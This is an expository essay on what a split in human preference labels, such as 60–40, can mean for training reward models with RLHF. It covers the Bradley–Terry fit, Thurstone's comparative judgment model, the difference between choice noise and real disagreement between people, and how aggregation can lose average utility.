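# Annotator disagreement and individual choice noise in split human preference labels

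## What a 60–40 split in preference labels leaves open

A preference label records one person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Companies that build large language models collect many of these labels and use them to train the models to give answers people like. People who label the same pair often choose differently. The preference split is the share of labels each response receives, such as 60% for response A and 40% for response B.

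A 60–40 split between responses A and B has at least two explanations. Annotators may hold stable, opposed preferences, so that the same 40% would choose B every time they were asked. Or they may all mildly prefer A but answer inconsistently, each choosing B 40% of the time. Both produce the same percentages, but a developer who knew which explanation was true would have reason to train the model differently.

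### How people compare two responses

The simplest version of the procedure is on Chatbot Arena, a free public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and presses one of four buttons: "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Developers also pay people to compare responses. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and gave them between four and nine responses at a time to rank. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

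Developers ask people to compare answers rather than write good ones mostly because comparing is easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct response. In their example of a labelled pair, from the PRISM dataset, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person chose the second. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give an example with no factual answer to check, in which the prompt is a request for a drink and one response suggests coffee and the other tea.

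If 40% of labels favoured Zuma, we would guess that those labellers did not know the answer or did not check it. We can't make that guess about the tea drinkers, and many real pairs fall between these two cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several labels per pair. Labellers disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides were rarer, at 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The team then read samples of the disputed pairs and found that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical level or an ambiguous prompt. They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than error. That is plausible, but although inspecting the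 pairs establishes that the labellers had something to disagree about, it can't establish that any one of them would have given the same answer the next day.

### From labels to a score

Training needs a number to push upwards, and a pile of choices is not a number. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. In practice they usually take an existing language model, remove its last layer and attach an output that produces the score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ for the scores of two responses to prompt $x$. The chance that a label favours A is then

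$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. These figures depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For one pair with 100 labels, 60 of them for A, and a score gap of $d$, the log-likelihood is $60\log\sigma(d) + 40\log(1-\sigma(d))$. Its derivative, $60 - 100\,\sigma(d)$, is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.60$, so $d = \ln(0.60/0.40) \approx 0.41$. A real reward model shares its parameters across many thousands of pairs, so it will not reproduce every split exactly. Sharing parameters also lets it learn from pairs with only one label each, because labels on similar pairs serve the same purpose as repeated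 labels on one pair.

So the fitted gap for a 60–40 split is about 0.41, whoever supplied the labels. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give each annotator a separate probability of choosing A, average those probabilities, and fit the reward model to the average. Any two groups with the same average therefore produce the same fit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about annotators. On their account, comparison data encode the probability that one response beats another, however that probability arose, and the Bradley–Terry fit recovers it whenever scores can represent it.

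The arithmetic above gives the same best-fitting gap of 0.41 whether the 40% of choices for B are measurement error or the 0.60 is the share of people who always choose A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reading of the formula, which adopts the first explanation by assuming that there is one true reward, that each label is a noisy measurement of it, and that annotators are interchangeable.

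(Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit anything. A 60–40 split then enters training exactly as a unanimous one would, and even the 0.41 disappears.)

### From a score to a trained model

The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues ran it in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked model responses to about 33,000 more prompts, and the rankings were used to train a reward model. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

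Left alone, this last step can go wrong, because a reward model is only an estimate and a language model trained hard against it may find text that scores well for bad reasons. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, represented by its probability of giving each possible response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the end of the imitation step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

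Without the penalty, a gap of 0.41 has the same effect under this objective as any other gap of the same sign, because the model that maximizes expected reward always gives the higher-scoring response. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, labels split 51–49 and the better response scores only 0.04 higher, yet the model gives it every time. With the penalty, the outcome is less extreme and depends on $\beta$ and on what the model tended to say before, which has no particular connection with how many people preferred each response.

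### Few labels per person, and fewer repeats

Many datasets do not show a split on any given pair, because only one person labelled it. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work and give cost as the reason. MultiPref has four labels on each pair, but *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong a preference is, used one of the four at random in its experiments to resemble ordinary RLHF data. It also ignored ties, which made up about 26% of the labels. A split such as 60–40 likewise leaves out ties, because it counts only the labels that choose a side.

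*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public collections of preference labels. The oldest, HH, holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, with one person per prompt. It has no published record of who made each choice, so nobody can link labels by the same person. PRISM records which of its 1,500 participants made each comparison, but half of them made 19 or fewer, and each prompt again has only one labeller. Community Alignment, which the same researchers collected to address these limits, has 3,603 people and a median of 67 comparisons per person. At least ten people responded to each of 2,582 of its prompts.

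Ten labels from ten people on one prompt reveal a split, but not how any of the ten would answer if asked again. Finding that out requires a same-person repeat, a second label from the same person on the same pair of responses. Chatbot Arena unintentionally collects something close to this. Chen and colleagues could follow 24,508 voter identifiers, derived from network addresses, for a month or longer, and some of those voters judged the same two models more than once. But visitors write their own prompts, and when a voter judges the same two models on a new prompt, the responses being compared are also new.

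### Three populations that all yield 60%

Suppose a very large number of people each label the drinks prompt once, with coffee as response A and tea as response B, and 60 per cent of the labels favour coffee. Each person has a choice probability, which is their chance of picking A each time they see the pair. The three populations below all fit this split.

| Population | Who is in it | Choice probability for A | Share of labels for A | Labels against the person's own more frequent choice |
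|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOISE | everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 40% |
| SPLIT | 60% of people | 1 | 0.60 + 0 = 0.60 | 0% |
| | 40% of people | 0 | | |
| MIXED | 60% of people | 0.85 | 0.51 + 0.09 = 0.60 | 18% |
| | 40% of people | 0.225 | | |

The NOISE population contains only choice noise, which is variation in one person's answers to the same comparison. Everyone leans towards coffee but picks tea fairly often. The 0.60 need not mean carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, discuss an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts and allow that this can be a real but weak preference, worth training on. They distinguish it from two other cases that can produce the same frequency, a person with no preference and a person who follows something irrelevant, such as which response came first on the screen.

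SPLIT contains only persistent disagreement, meaning variation between people in their choice probabilities. Coffee drinkers choose coffee, tea drinkers choose tea, and all of them would answer the same way if asked again. Zhang and colleagues give a higher-stakes example, in which a person tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One group of users wants a reply that affirms their faith, and another wants a secular one. Probably few people in either group would switch from day to day.

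MIXED has both ingredients and is presumably nearer to life than either extreme. Most of its people usually choose coffee, the rest usually choose tea, and all of them sometimes do the other thing. Out of every 100 labels, 51 are for coffee from people who usually choose it and 9 are for coffee from people who usually choose tea. Another 9 are for tea from the coffee side, and the remaining 31 are for tea from the tea side. The two nines make up the 18% in the table. (Thurstone's model, in which the felt value of each option varies from moment to moment, gives one account of where probabilities like 0.85 come from.)

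A 60–40 split could also arise if 20% of people always choose coffee and the other 80% have no preference but flip a coin because the form has no option for a tie. Half of the coin flips land on coffee, so its share of the labels is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) treats such hidden non-answers as a separate source of disagreement and proves that one anonymous forced choice per person cannot reveal which source produced the split.

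A developer who has only the 60–40 split must still decide how to train the model, and there are three broad options. Collapse gives everyone the response with the highest fitted score, which here is coffee. Matching produces responses in the same proportions as the split, so six answers in ten suggest coffee and four suggest tea. Personalization gives each person the response the developer estimates that person prefers.

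What the split implies for training depends on which population produced the labels. In SPLIT, collapse gives 40% of people a drink they would always turn down, whereas personalization could satisfy everybody. In NOISE, personalization has no differences between people to work with. A developer who tried it by taking each person's single label at face value would classify 40% of people as tea drinkers, although everyone leans towards coffee. In MIXED, the same method would misclassify 18% of people, while collapse would give 40% a response they choose less than a quarter of the time. Matching is harder to judge, because in NOISE it serves tea 40% of the time to people who more often choose coffee. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a person who sometimes picks tea is making a mistake or wants tea on those occasions.

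## Thurstone's model: noise within a person and differences between people

In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published a model of comparison that allows for both explanations of a 60–40 split. His examples were lifted weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. He started from the observation that a person who compares the same two objects more than once does not always give the same answer. He worked out the reasoning in *Psychophysical Analysis* and then stated the general law in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*.

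### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone supposed that whenever a person looks at an object, some process inside them registers how heavy, grey or excellent it is. He chose a neutral name for it, the discriminal process, so that his argument would not depend on whether the process was mental or physiological. The same object sets off slightly different processes on different occasions. The most common one defines the object's scale value, $S$, and the standard deviation around it is the object's discriminal dispersion, $\tau$. Ambiguous objects have large dispersions. Thurstone's examples were a beautiful but unusual handwriting and a specimen in German script, which might provoke prejudices unrelated to the quality of the writing.

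To compare two objects, a person needs a process for each, and picks the object whose process stands higher at that moment. The gap between the two changes from one occasion to the next. Its mean is $S_1 - S_2$ and its variance is $\tau_1^2 + \tau_2^2 - 2r\tau_1\tau_2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgment. (A person in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which makes $r$ positive and the gap steadier.) If the gap varies normally, and the person picks object 1 whenever it is above zero, then

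$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{\tau_1^2 + \tau_2^2 - 2r\,\tau_1\tau_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Thurstone wrote the law the other way round, because an experimenter starts with a proportion and wants the scale values:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\tau_1^2 + \tau_2^2 - 2r\,\tau_1\tau_2}.$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the value of $z$ that corresponds to the observed proportion. For 60% it is 0.253.

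A single pair supplies one such equation and leaves the dispersions and the correlation unknown, but comparing more objects can make the system solvable. Thurstone assumed that $r$ was the same for every pair and counted $2n-1$ unknowns for $n$ objects against $n(n-1)/2$ equations. The smallest solvable set is therefore five objects, with nine unknowns and ten equations. He also offered simplifications to make the calculation easier by hand. Case III sets $r$ to zero. Case IV also assumes that the dispersions are nearly equal, which makes the equation linear. Case V assumes they are exactly equal and uses their common value as the unit, which leaves $S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,x_{12}$. A 60–40 split then puts coffee 0.36 units above tea. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling, and he wanted an experimental test before anyone assumed equal dispersions.

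Böckenholt (2006), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, calls the distinctions between these later cases misleading, because different assumptions about dispersions and correlations can imply the same choice proportions. For example, two objects with dispersions of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 yield the same proportions as two uncorrelated objects with dispersions of 0.71.

Replacing the normal curve in Case V with a logistic one gives the Bradley–Terry model. The substitution hardly matters for a single pair, because the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere once their units match (Andrich, *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, 1978).

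### One observer many times, or many observers once

All of this concerns one observer who compares each pair often enough to yield a proportion. This is Case I, and Thurstone held that the law applies fundamentally to it. In Case II he applied the same equation to a group in which each person compares each pair only once.

Extending the model from one observer to a group needs an assumption that Case I did not. For one observer, Thurstone defined the scale so that the discriminal processes would be normally distributed on it. He could not do the same for a group, because the scale was already set and the values that different people perceive in an object may not be normally distributed on it. He thought they probably would be for weights. He was less certain about handwriting and English composition, but considered the assumption safe there too if the group was not "split in some curious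 way" by prejudices for or against particular features. By 1931, in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, he was mentioning the two designs together, saying that a slight majority of judgments will favour the better of two specimens whether they are shown repeatedly to one subject or once to a group.

In Case II, people can differ widely, and the equation will still give the average positions correctly as long as their pooled perceptions form a normal distribution. But while the dispersion in Case I measures how much one observer wavers, in Case II it combines that with differences between observers in unknown proportions. Andrich shows algebraically that the variance among subjects becomes part of Thurstone's error variance. This matters little if the aim is to rank handwriting by its average excellence, but a developer choosing between collapse and personalization needs to know how much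 of the dispersion comes from each source.

Reward modelling also extends a model of one person's choices to many people. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that the founding work on choice models described individuals.

### Splitting the dispersion in two

To separate the two sources, write the felt difference between coffee and tea, for person $i$ on occasion $t$, as

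$$D_{it} = d + b_i + e_{it}.$$

The first term, $d$, is the average difference in coffee's favour. The second, $b_i$, is person $i$'s lasting deviation from that average, with mean zero and variance $B$ across people. The third, $e_{it}$, is a new fluctuation on each occasion, with mean zero and variance $W$. Suppose $b_i$ and $e_{it}$ are normal and independent, and the person chooses coffee whenever $D_{it}$ is positive.

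If the same person keeps answering, only $e_{it}$ varies, so that person's choice probability is

$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d + b_i}{\sqrt{W}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's Case I. If a new person supplies each label, $b_i$ varies as well. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal and its variance is the sum of theirs, so

$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{B + W}}\right).$$

This is Case II, where the expected split depends on $B$ and $W$ only through their sum, so moving variance from one to the other doesn't change it.

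$B$ covers only relative taste, such as a particular fondness for tea. If someone likes every drink more than most people do, that liking adds the same amount to coffee and to tea, so it cancels when they compare the two, as Andrich shows for Thurstone's generous mood.

If the total standard deviation is the unit, then $B + W = 1$ and a 60–40 split requires $d = 0.253$. Case V gives 0.36 for the same distance because its unit, the dispersion of a single object, is smaller. A person leans towards coffee, meaning that they choose it with probability above one half, when $d + b_i$ is positive. The share of people who lean towards coffee is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{B})$.

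| Variance between people, $B$ | Variance within a person, $W$ | Labels for coffee | People who lean towards coffee | Choice probabilities of the middle two-thirds of people | Labels against the person's own lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 100% | all 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 60% | 79% | 47% to 73% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 26% to 91% | 24% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 0% or 100% | 0% |

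With $B = 0$ this is the NOISE population from the drinks example, and with $B = 1$ it is SPLIT.

When a split is close, even a little variance between people means that many of them lean towards the less popular response. At $B = 0.1$, lasting differences between people make up a tenth of the variance, and 21% of people lean towards tea, because the average difference of 0.253 is smaller than the standard deviation of individual taste, 0.316. At a 90–10 split, practically nobody leans towards the less popular response at the same $B$, and only 10% do even at $B = 1$.

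The table assumes that tastes are normally distributed, and a single split cannot test that assumption. Normal distributions are symmetrical, so in this model the response with more labels always has more people leaning towards it. Suppose instead that 40% of people always choose coffee and the other 60% choose it one time in three. Coffee gets 0.40 + 0.20 = 60% of the labels, although most people lean towards tea. Thurstone's proviso about curious splits excludes populations like this one.

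### What a third option reveals

With three options, one scale has to fit three choice proportions. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack food experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. In Case V, distances on the scale must add up. The first two proportions correspond to distances of 0.99 and 0.20, so KitKat should be about 1.20 above fruit snacks and be chosen over them 88% of the time. Bradley–Terry also gives 88%, far above the observed 61%.

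Si describes a population that would produce all three figures without any choice noise. In it, 58% of people rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks, and 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's. The remaining 39% put fruit snacks first, with 23% preferring KitKat to M&M's and 16% the reverse. Another possibility is that people find chocolate hard to compare with fruit and answer those questions less consistently. Varied tastes would raise $B$ for the pairs that include fruit, while difficulty would raise $W$, and either would pull the proportions for those pairs towards 50%. Si tested both explanations on the snack data and on judgments of how similar images look, and found that differences between people explained the choices better than difficulty did.

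Pooled labels can violate Bradley–Terry even when every individual's choices follow it. If tastes and noise are both normal, and the total variance is the same for every pair, pooled choices still satisfy Case V. Bradley–Terry uses a logistic curve, which lacks this property. Shirali and colleagues prove this with two equally common types of people. One type scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 1, 2 and 4. In the pooled labels, the second response beats the first 73.1% of the time, the third beats the second 80.6% of the time, and the third beats the first 91.7% of the time. Those proportions correspond to score gaps of 1.00, 1.42 and 2.40, but Bradley–Terry requires the last gap to equal the sum of the other two, 2.42. Detecting such a small discrepancy would take over 100,000 labels on each pair. The discrepancy is much larger in the snack data.

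### Models that keep the two variances apart

Böckenholt traces psychologists' use of separate terms for the two sources to Bock (1958), who gave each person a separate mean value for each option and added a random part that changes from one evaluation to the next. Takane (1987) extended this hierarchical model to allow many patterns of correlation in individual tastes so that, for example, people who are unusually fond of one chocolate bar can also tend to be fond of another.

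In Thurstone's original model, a judge who keeps one fixed value for each option through a whole session can never choose coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee. *Thurstonian Covariance and Correlation Structures for Multiple Judgment Paired Comparison Data* notes that the model gives every such circular pattern a probability of zero. Takane also added a separate random error for each pair, which allows a judge with settled tastes to make circular choices occasionally.

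Fitting such models requires several choices from each judge, because the two variances cannot be separated with only one ranking per judge. The models can also let tastes drift over time. Böckenholt fitted such a model to voting data from before and after the 1992 presidential election.

Economists arrived at a similar structure with the logistic curve. In a mixed logit, each person attaches their own weights to an option's measured attributes, such as price or length, and a random term is added afresh at every choice. For a single pair this amounts to averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over people:

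$$P(A) = \int \sigma(d + b)\, f(b)\, db,$$

where $f$ is the distribution of tastes. It need not be normal, and may have two humps or consist of a few distinct types. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, cite a proof by McFadden and Train that a mixed logit can approximate any choice model, with any distribution of preferences, as closely as one likes. A model that flexible will fit a 60–40 split whatever produced it, so a good fit is poor evidence about the cause.

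### Telling scale from taste

Even many choices per person cannot separate strength of preference from noise if people differ in how noisy they are. Person $i$'s choice probability is then $\Phi\big((d + b_i)/\sqrt{W_i}\big)$, which stays the same if the felt difference and the standard deviation of the noise both double. An annotator who picks the longer response 60% of the time may care little about length, or may care a good deal but be easily swayed by things outside the model, such as layout. Choice modellers call these differences in noise between people scale heterogeneity, because they multiply all of a person's weights by a common factor.

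The common factor is not enough to isolate scale, even though an inattentive annotator should have small weights on length, tone and accuracy alike. Hess and Train explain why with an example about appliance shoppers. Shoppers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond to attractive financing, while those who dislike borrowing want only rebates. Suppose the two weights have a correlation of 0.3 across shoppers. Scale and a general liking for incentives may both raise that figure, while the shoppers who avoid debt lower it by an unknown amount. The data show only the total correlation, not how much each source contributes. Many researchers had claimed to isolate scale with the generalized multinomial logit. Hess and Train reply that its usual form assumes scale is the only source of correlation, and so attributes all the correlation to scale. An earlier paper, *Can Scale and Coefficient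 Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, had already called such attempts misguided.

The same difficulty affects estimates of $B$ from preference labels. Suppose everybody feels the same difference in coffee's favour, but half of them are about three times as noisy as the rest. The steadier half chooses coffee 65% of the time and the noisier half 55%, which gives a 60–40 split. Anyone who fitted a model with a single $W$ would mistake the gap between the halves for a difference in taste. But as long as the noise favours neither drink, anyone who chooses tea most of the time feels a difference in tea's favour, however noisy they are. Estimating the share of people who lean each way therefore doesn't require separating scale from taste, but estimating the strength of their preferences does.

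## Giving everyone the response with the highest average utility

The case for collapse depends on the assumption that the fitted score estimates average utility, which is how much people value a response on average. This assumption holds for the NOISE population but can fail badly for SPLIT.

### When everyone shares the preference

Everyone in NOISE chooses coffee 60% of the time, so the fitted gap of 0.405 is also how much each of them values coffee above tea, in units of their own choice noise. Pooling their labels is equivalent to asking one person many times. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that with a single annotator, the fitted scores converge on that annotator's true rewards as labels accumulate.

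Always suggesting coffee is then the best policy for every person. If labellers choose tea by mistake, and not because they want it at that moment, a model that suggested tea 40% of the time would repeat their errors and lower utility by an average of 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.16 per answer. Pooling labels also makes the model more reliable than the labellers. A single label favours tea 40% of the time, but the majority of five labels does so 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels about 2%.

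Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, allow each response's utility to vary around its average for any reason, including differences between annotators. They prove that the fitted scores still rank responses by average utility if these deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Thurstone's Case V, with normal deviations, meets this condition. Collapse therefore still works when annotators disagree a good deal, as long as no response is more divisive than the others.

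### When some people care more

If each person in SPLIT gets a value of 1 from the drink they prefer and 0 from the other, always suggesting coffee yields an average of 0.60 and always suggesting tea yields 0.40. Any mixture of the two yields an average in between, so always suggesting coffee is still the best choice for a model that treats everyone alike, although 40% of people get a value of 0.

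If the tea drinkers care twice as much, so that tea is worth 2 to each of them, the average utility of tea is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, while that of coffee is still 0.60. Nobody's choice has changed, so the labels still split 60–40 and the fitted gap is still 0.405 in coffee's favour. Collapse therefore still picks coffee, which now has the lower average utility. This happens whenever the tea drinkers care more than 1.5 times as much as the coffee drinkers.

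Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model fitted to customers' labels makes it mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

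People who care more usually answer more consistently, so choice noise carries some information about intensity, but labels soon stop distinguishing strong preferences from even stronger ones. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people value one option 1 unit above the alternative and the other 30% value it $M$ units below. With $M = 3$, the average gap is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, yet the option wins 52.6% of the labels. With $M = 100$, the average gap is −29.3 and the option still wins 51.2%. The minority already reject the option almost every time, so it keeps a majority of the labels however large $M$ gets.

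### Why average utility at all

Saying that tea drinkers care twice as much assumes a common scale for different people's utilities. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one by measuring each person's utilities in units of that person's noise. This is questionable when some people's choices are noisier than others'.

The usual argument for averaging comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose theorem Aouad and colleagues cite. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. If society also treats people symmetrically, and is indifferent whenever every individual is, then it must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. (Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns gambles, whereas their utilities concern definite outcomes.)

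Shirali and colleagues base their case for averaging on what comparisons can reveal about people's rewards. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change that person's choice probabilities, so it should not change which response the model gives. Suppose Ann values coffee at 1 and tea at 2, while Bob values coffee at 4 and tea at 2. A rule that protects whoever is worse off compares the lower value for each drink, 1 for coffee and 2 for tea, and chooses tea. If 5 is subtracted from both of Bob's values, the lower values become −1 for coffee and −3 for tea, so the rule switches to coffee even though neither person would choose any differently. The average favours coffee by 0.5 in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards are unaffected by such shifts, and they take equal weights as the natural choice. They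 add that the choice of aggregation is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might have reason to give disadvantaged people more weight.

I think this argument is better at ruling out alternatives than at justifying the use of average utility, because it rests on the assumption that the objective should depend only on what we can learn from comparisons.

 A developer who wanted to protect the worst off could reply by collecting richer data, such as ratings.

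### The fitted score follows the average win rate

With only two responses, the fitted score ranks the majority's choice higher. With more, it ranks responses by their Borda count, the basis of a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Here, a response's Borda count is its average win rate, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for RLHF that the ranking matches the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof.

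For a single pair, the fit settles where the predicted share of labels equals the observed share, which is how a 60–40 split gives 0.405. When there are several responses, each score has to serve in several comparisons and may be unable to match them all. Let $q(z)$ be the chance that the rival in a comparison is $z$. If each response can have its own score, setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

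$$\sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_z q(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for the response, and the right-hand side is its observed average win rate. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate. Utilities affect the ranking only through win rates.

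If everyone has the same utilities, this does no harm, because a response with higher utility is more likely to be chosen over any given alternative. Shirali and colleagues show what can happen when utilities differ, using an example with three equally common types of people who compare summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
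| Value to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest win rate, so collapse gives everyone a medium summary. The fitted gap is only about 0.013, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model would remove most of its effect. But the gap grows as people choose more consistently. If they always chose the summary they valued more, medium would beat each of the others 67–33 and the fitted gap would be 0.69, while the average utilities would stay the same.

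Adding a response that hardly anyone wants can also change which of two others wins. Suppose 51% of people rank coffee first, then tea, then juice, and value them at 3, 1 and 0. The other 49% rank tea first, then juice, then coffee, and value them at 1, 0.5 and 0. Coffee has the highest average utility, 1.53 against 1.00 for tea, and a majority prefers it to either alternative. With only coffee and tea in the data, coffee wins. When juice is added, tea's average win rate is 74.5%, because everyone prefers tea to juice, while coffee's is 51%, so the reward model scores tea highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that a fitted model can rank responses wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. If developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, the model instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat and would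 choose coffee here.

For the same reason, the ranking depends on which responses the developer compares. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, however many labels there are. They also estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them, and the top answer for 136. The survey respondents were describing themselves rather than choosing between chatbot responses, so these figures show that ordinary patterns of opinion can produce the problem, but they don't measure how often it occurs in preference data.

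### Confident people count for less

Aouad and colleagues describe the same bias as an unequal weighting of people. They represent each person by a list of weights on response features, such as length, and assume that the differences between paired responses are normally distributed. The standard fit then recovers a weighted average of these lists, in which each person counts in proportion to their average $p(1-p)$ across pairs, where $p$ is their probability of choosing a given response in a pair. For a single pair, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 if the person chooses 50–50 and about 0.01 if they choose 99–1.

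In an example adapted from their appendix, half of the annotators put a weight of 2 on accuracy and −1 on length, and the other half put 0 on accuracy and 1 on length. On average, the annotators care about accuracy and are indifferent to length. The second half have weaker preferences and so answer less consistently, which gives them more influence on the fitted model. As a result, the model rewards length about 0.23 times as much as accuracy.

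Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, the weight on very strong preferences falls in inverse proportion to their strength, so a person's influence levels off instead of vanishing. This is milder than their conclusion that, in the limit, the fit ignores the most confident people. The formula's result agrees with their example of the 30% minority, whose labels still count however large $M$ becomes, though their influence stops growing.

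Siththaranjan and colleagues observe the same flattening of extreme utilities, which limits the influence of people with strong preferences. They say this hurts the students who need the Pell Grant, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How much average utility can be lost

Changing the fitting method cannot fully remove the problem. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited anonymous labels, no algorithm can recover the mean reward for every possible pair of annotators. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility can be lost as a result. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is worst. A method with a distortion of 2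 might achieve only half the best possible average utility.

They give every utility a value between 0 and 1 and assume that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The constant $k$ sets how closely choices follow utilities. At $k = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

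$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 at $k = 1$ and 2.53 at $k = 5$.

The proof constructs a case in which the labels can't distinguish one valuable response from many ordinary ones. At $k = 5$, let about 20% of people value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, and let the other 80% value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses $a$, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more often than not. These tendencies cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50–50, even though $a$ has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08. Weakening the majority's preference further, and adjusting the group sizes to keep the splits even, raises the ratio of these averages to the bound.

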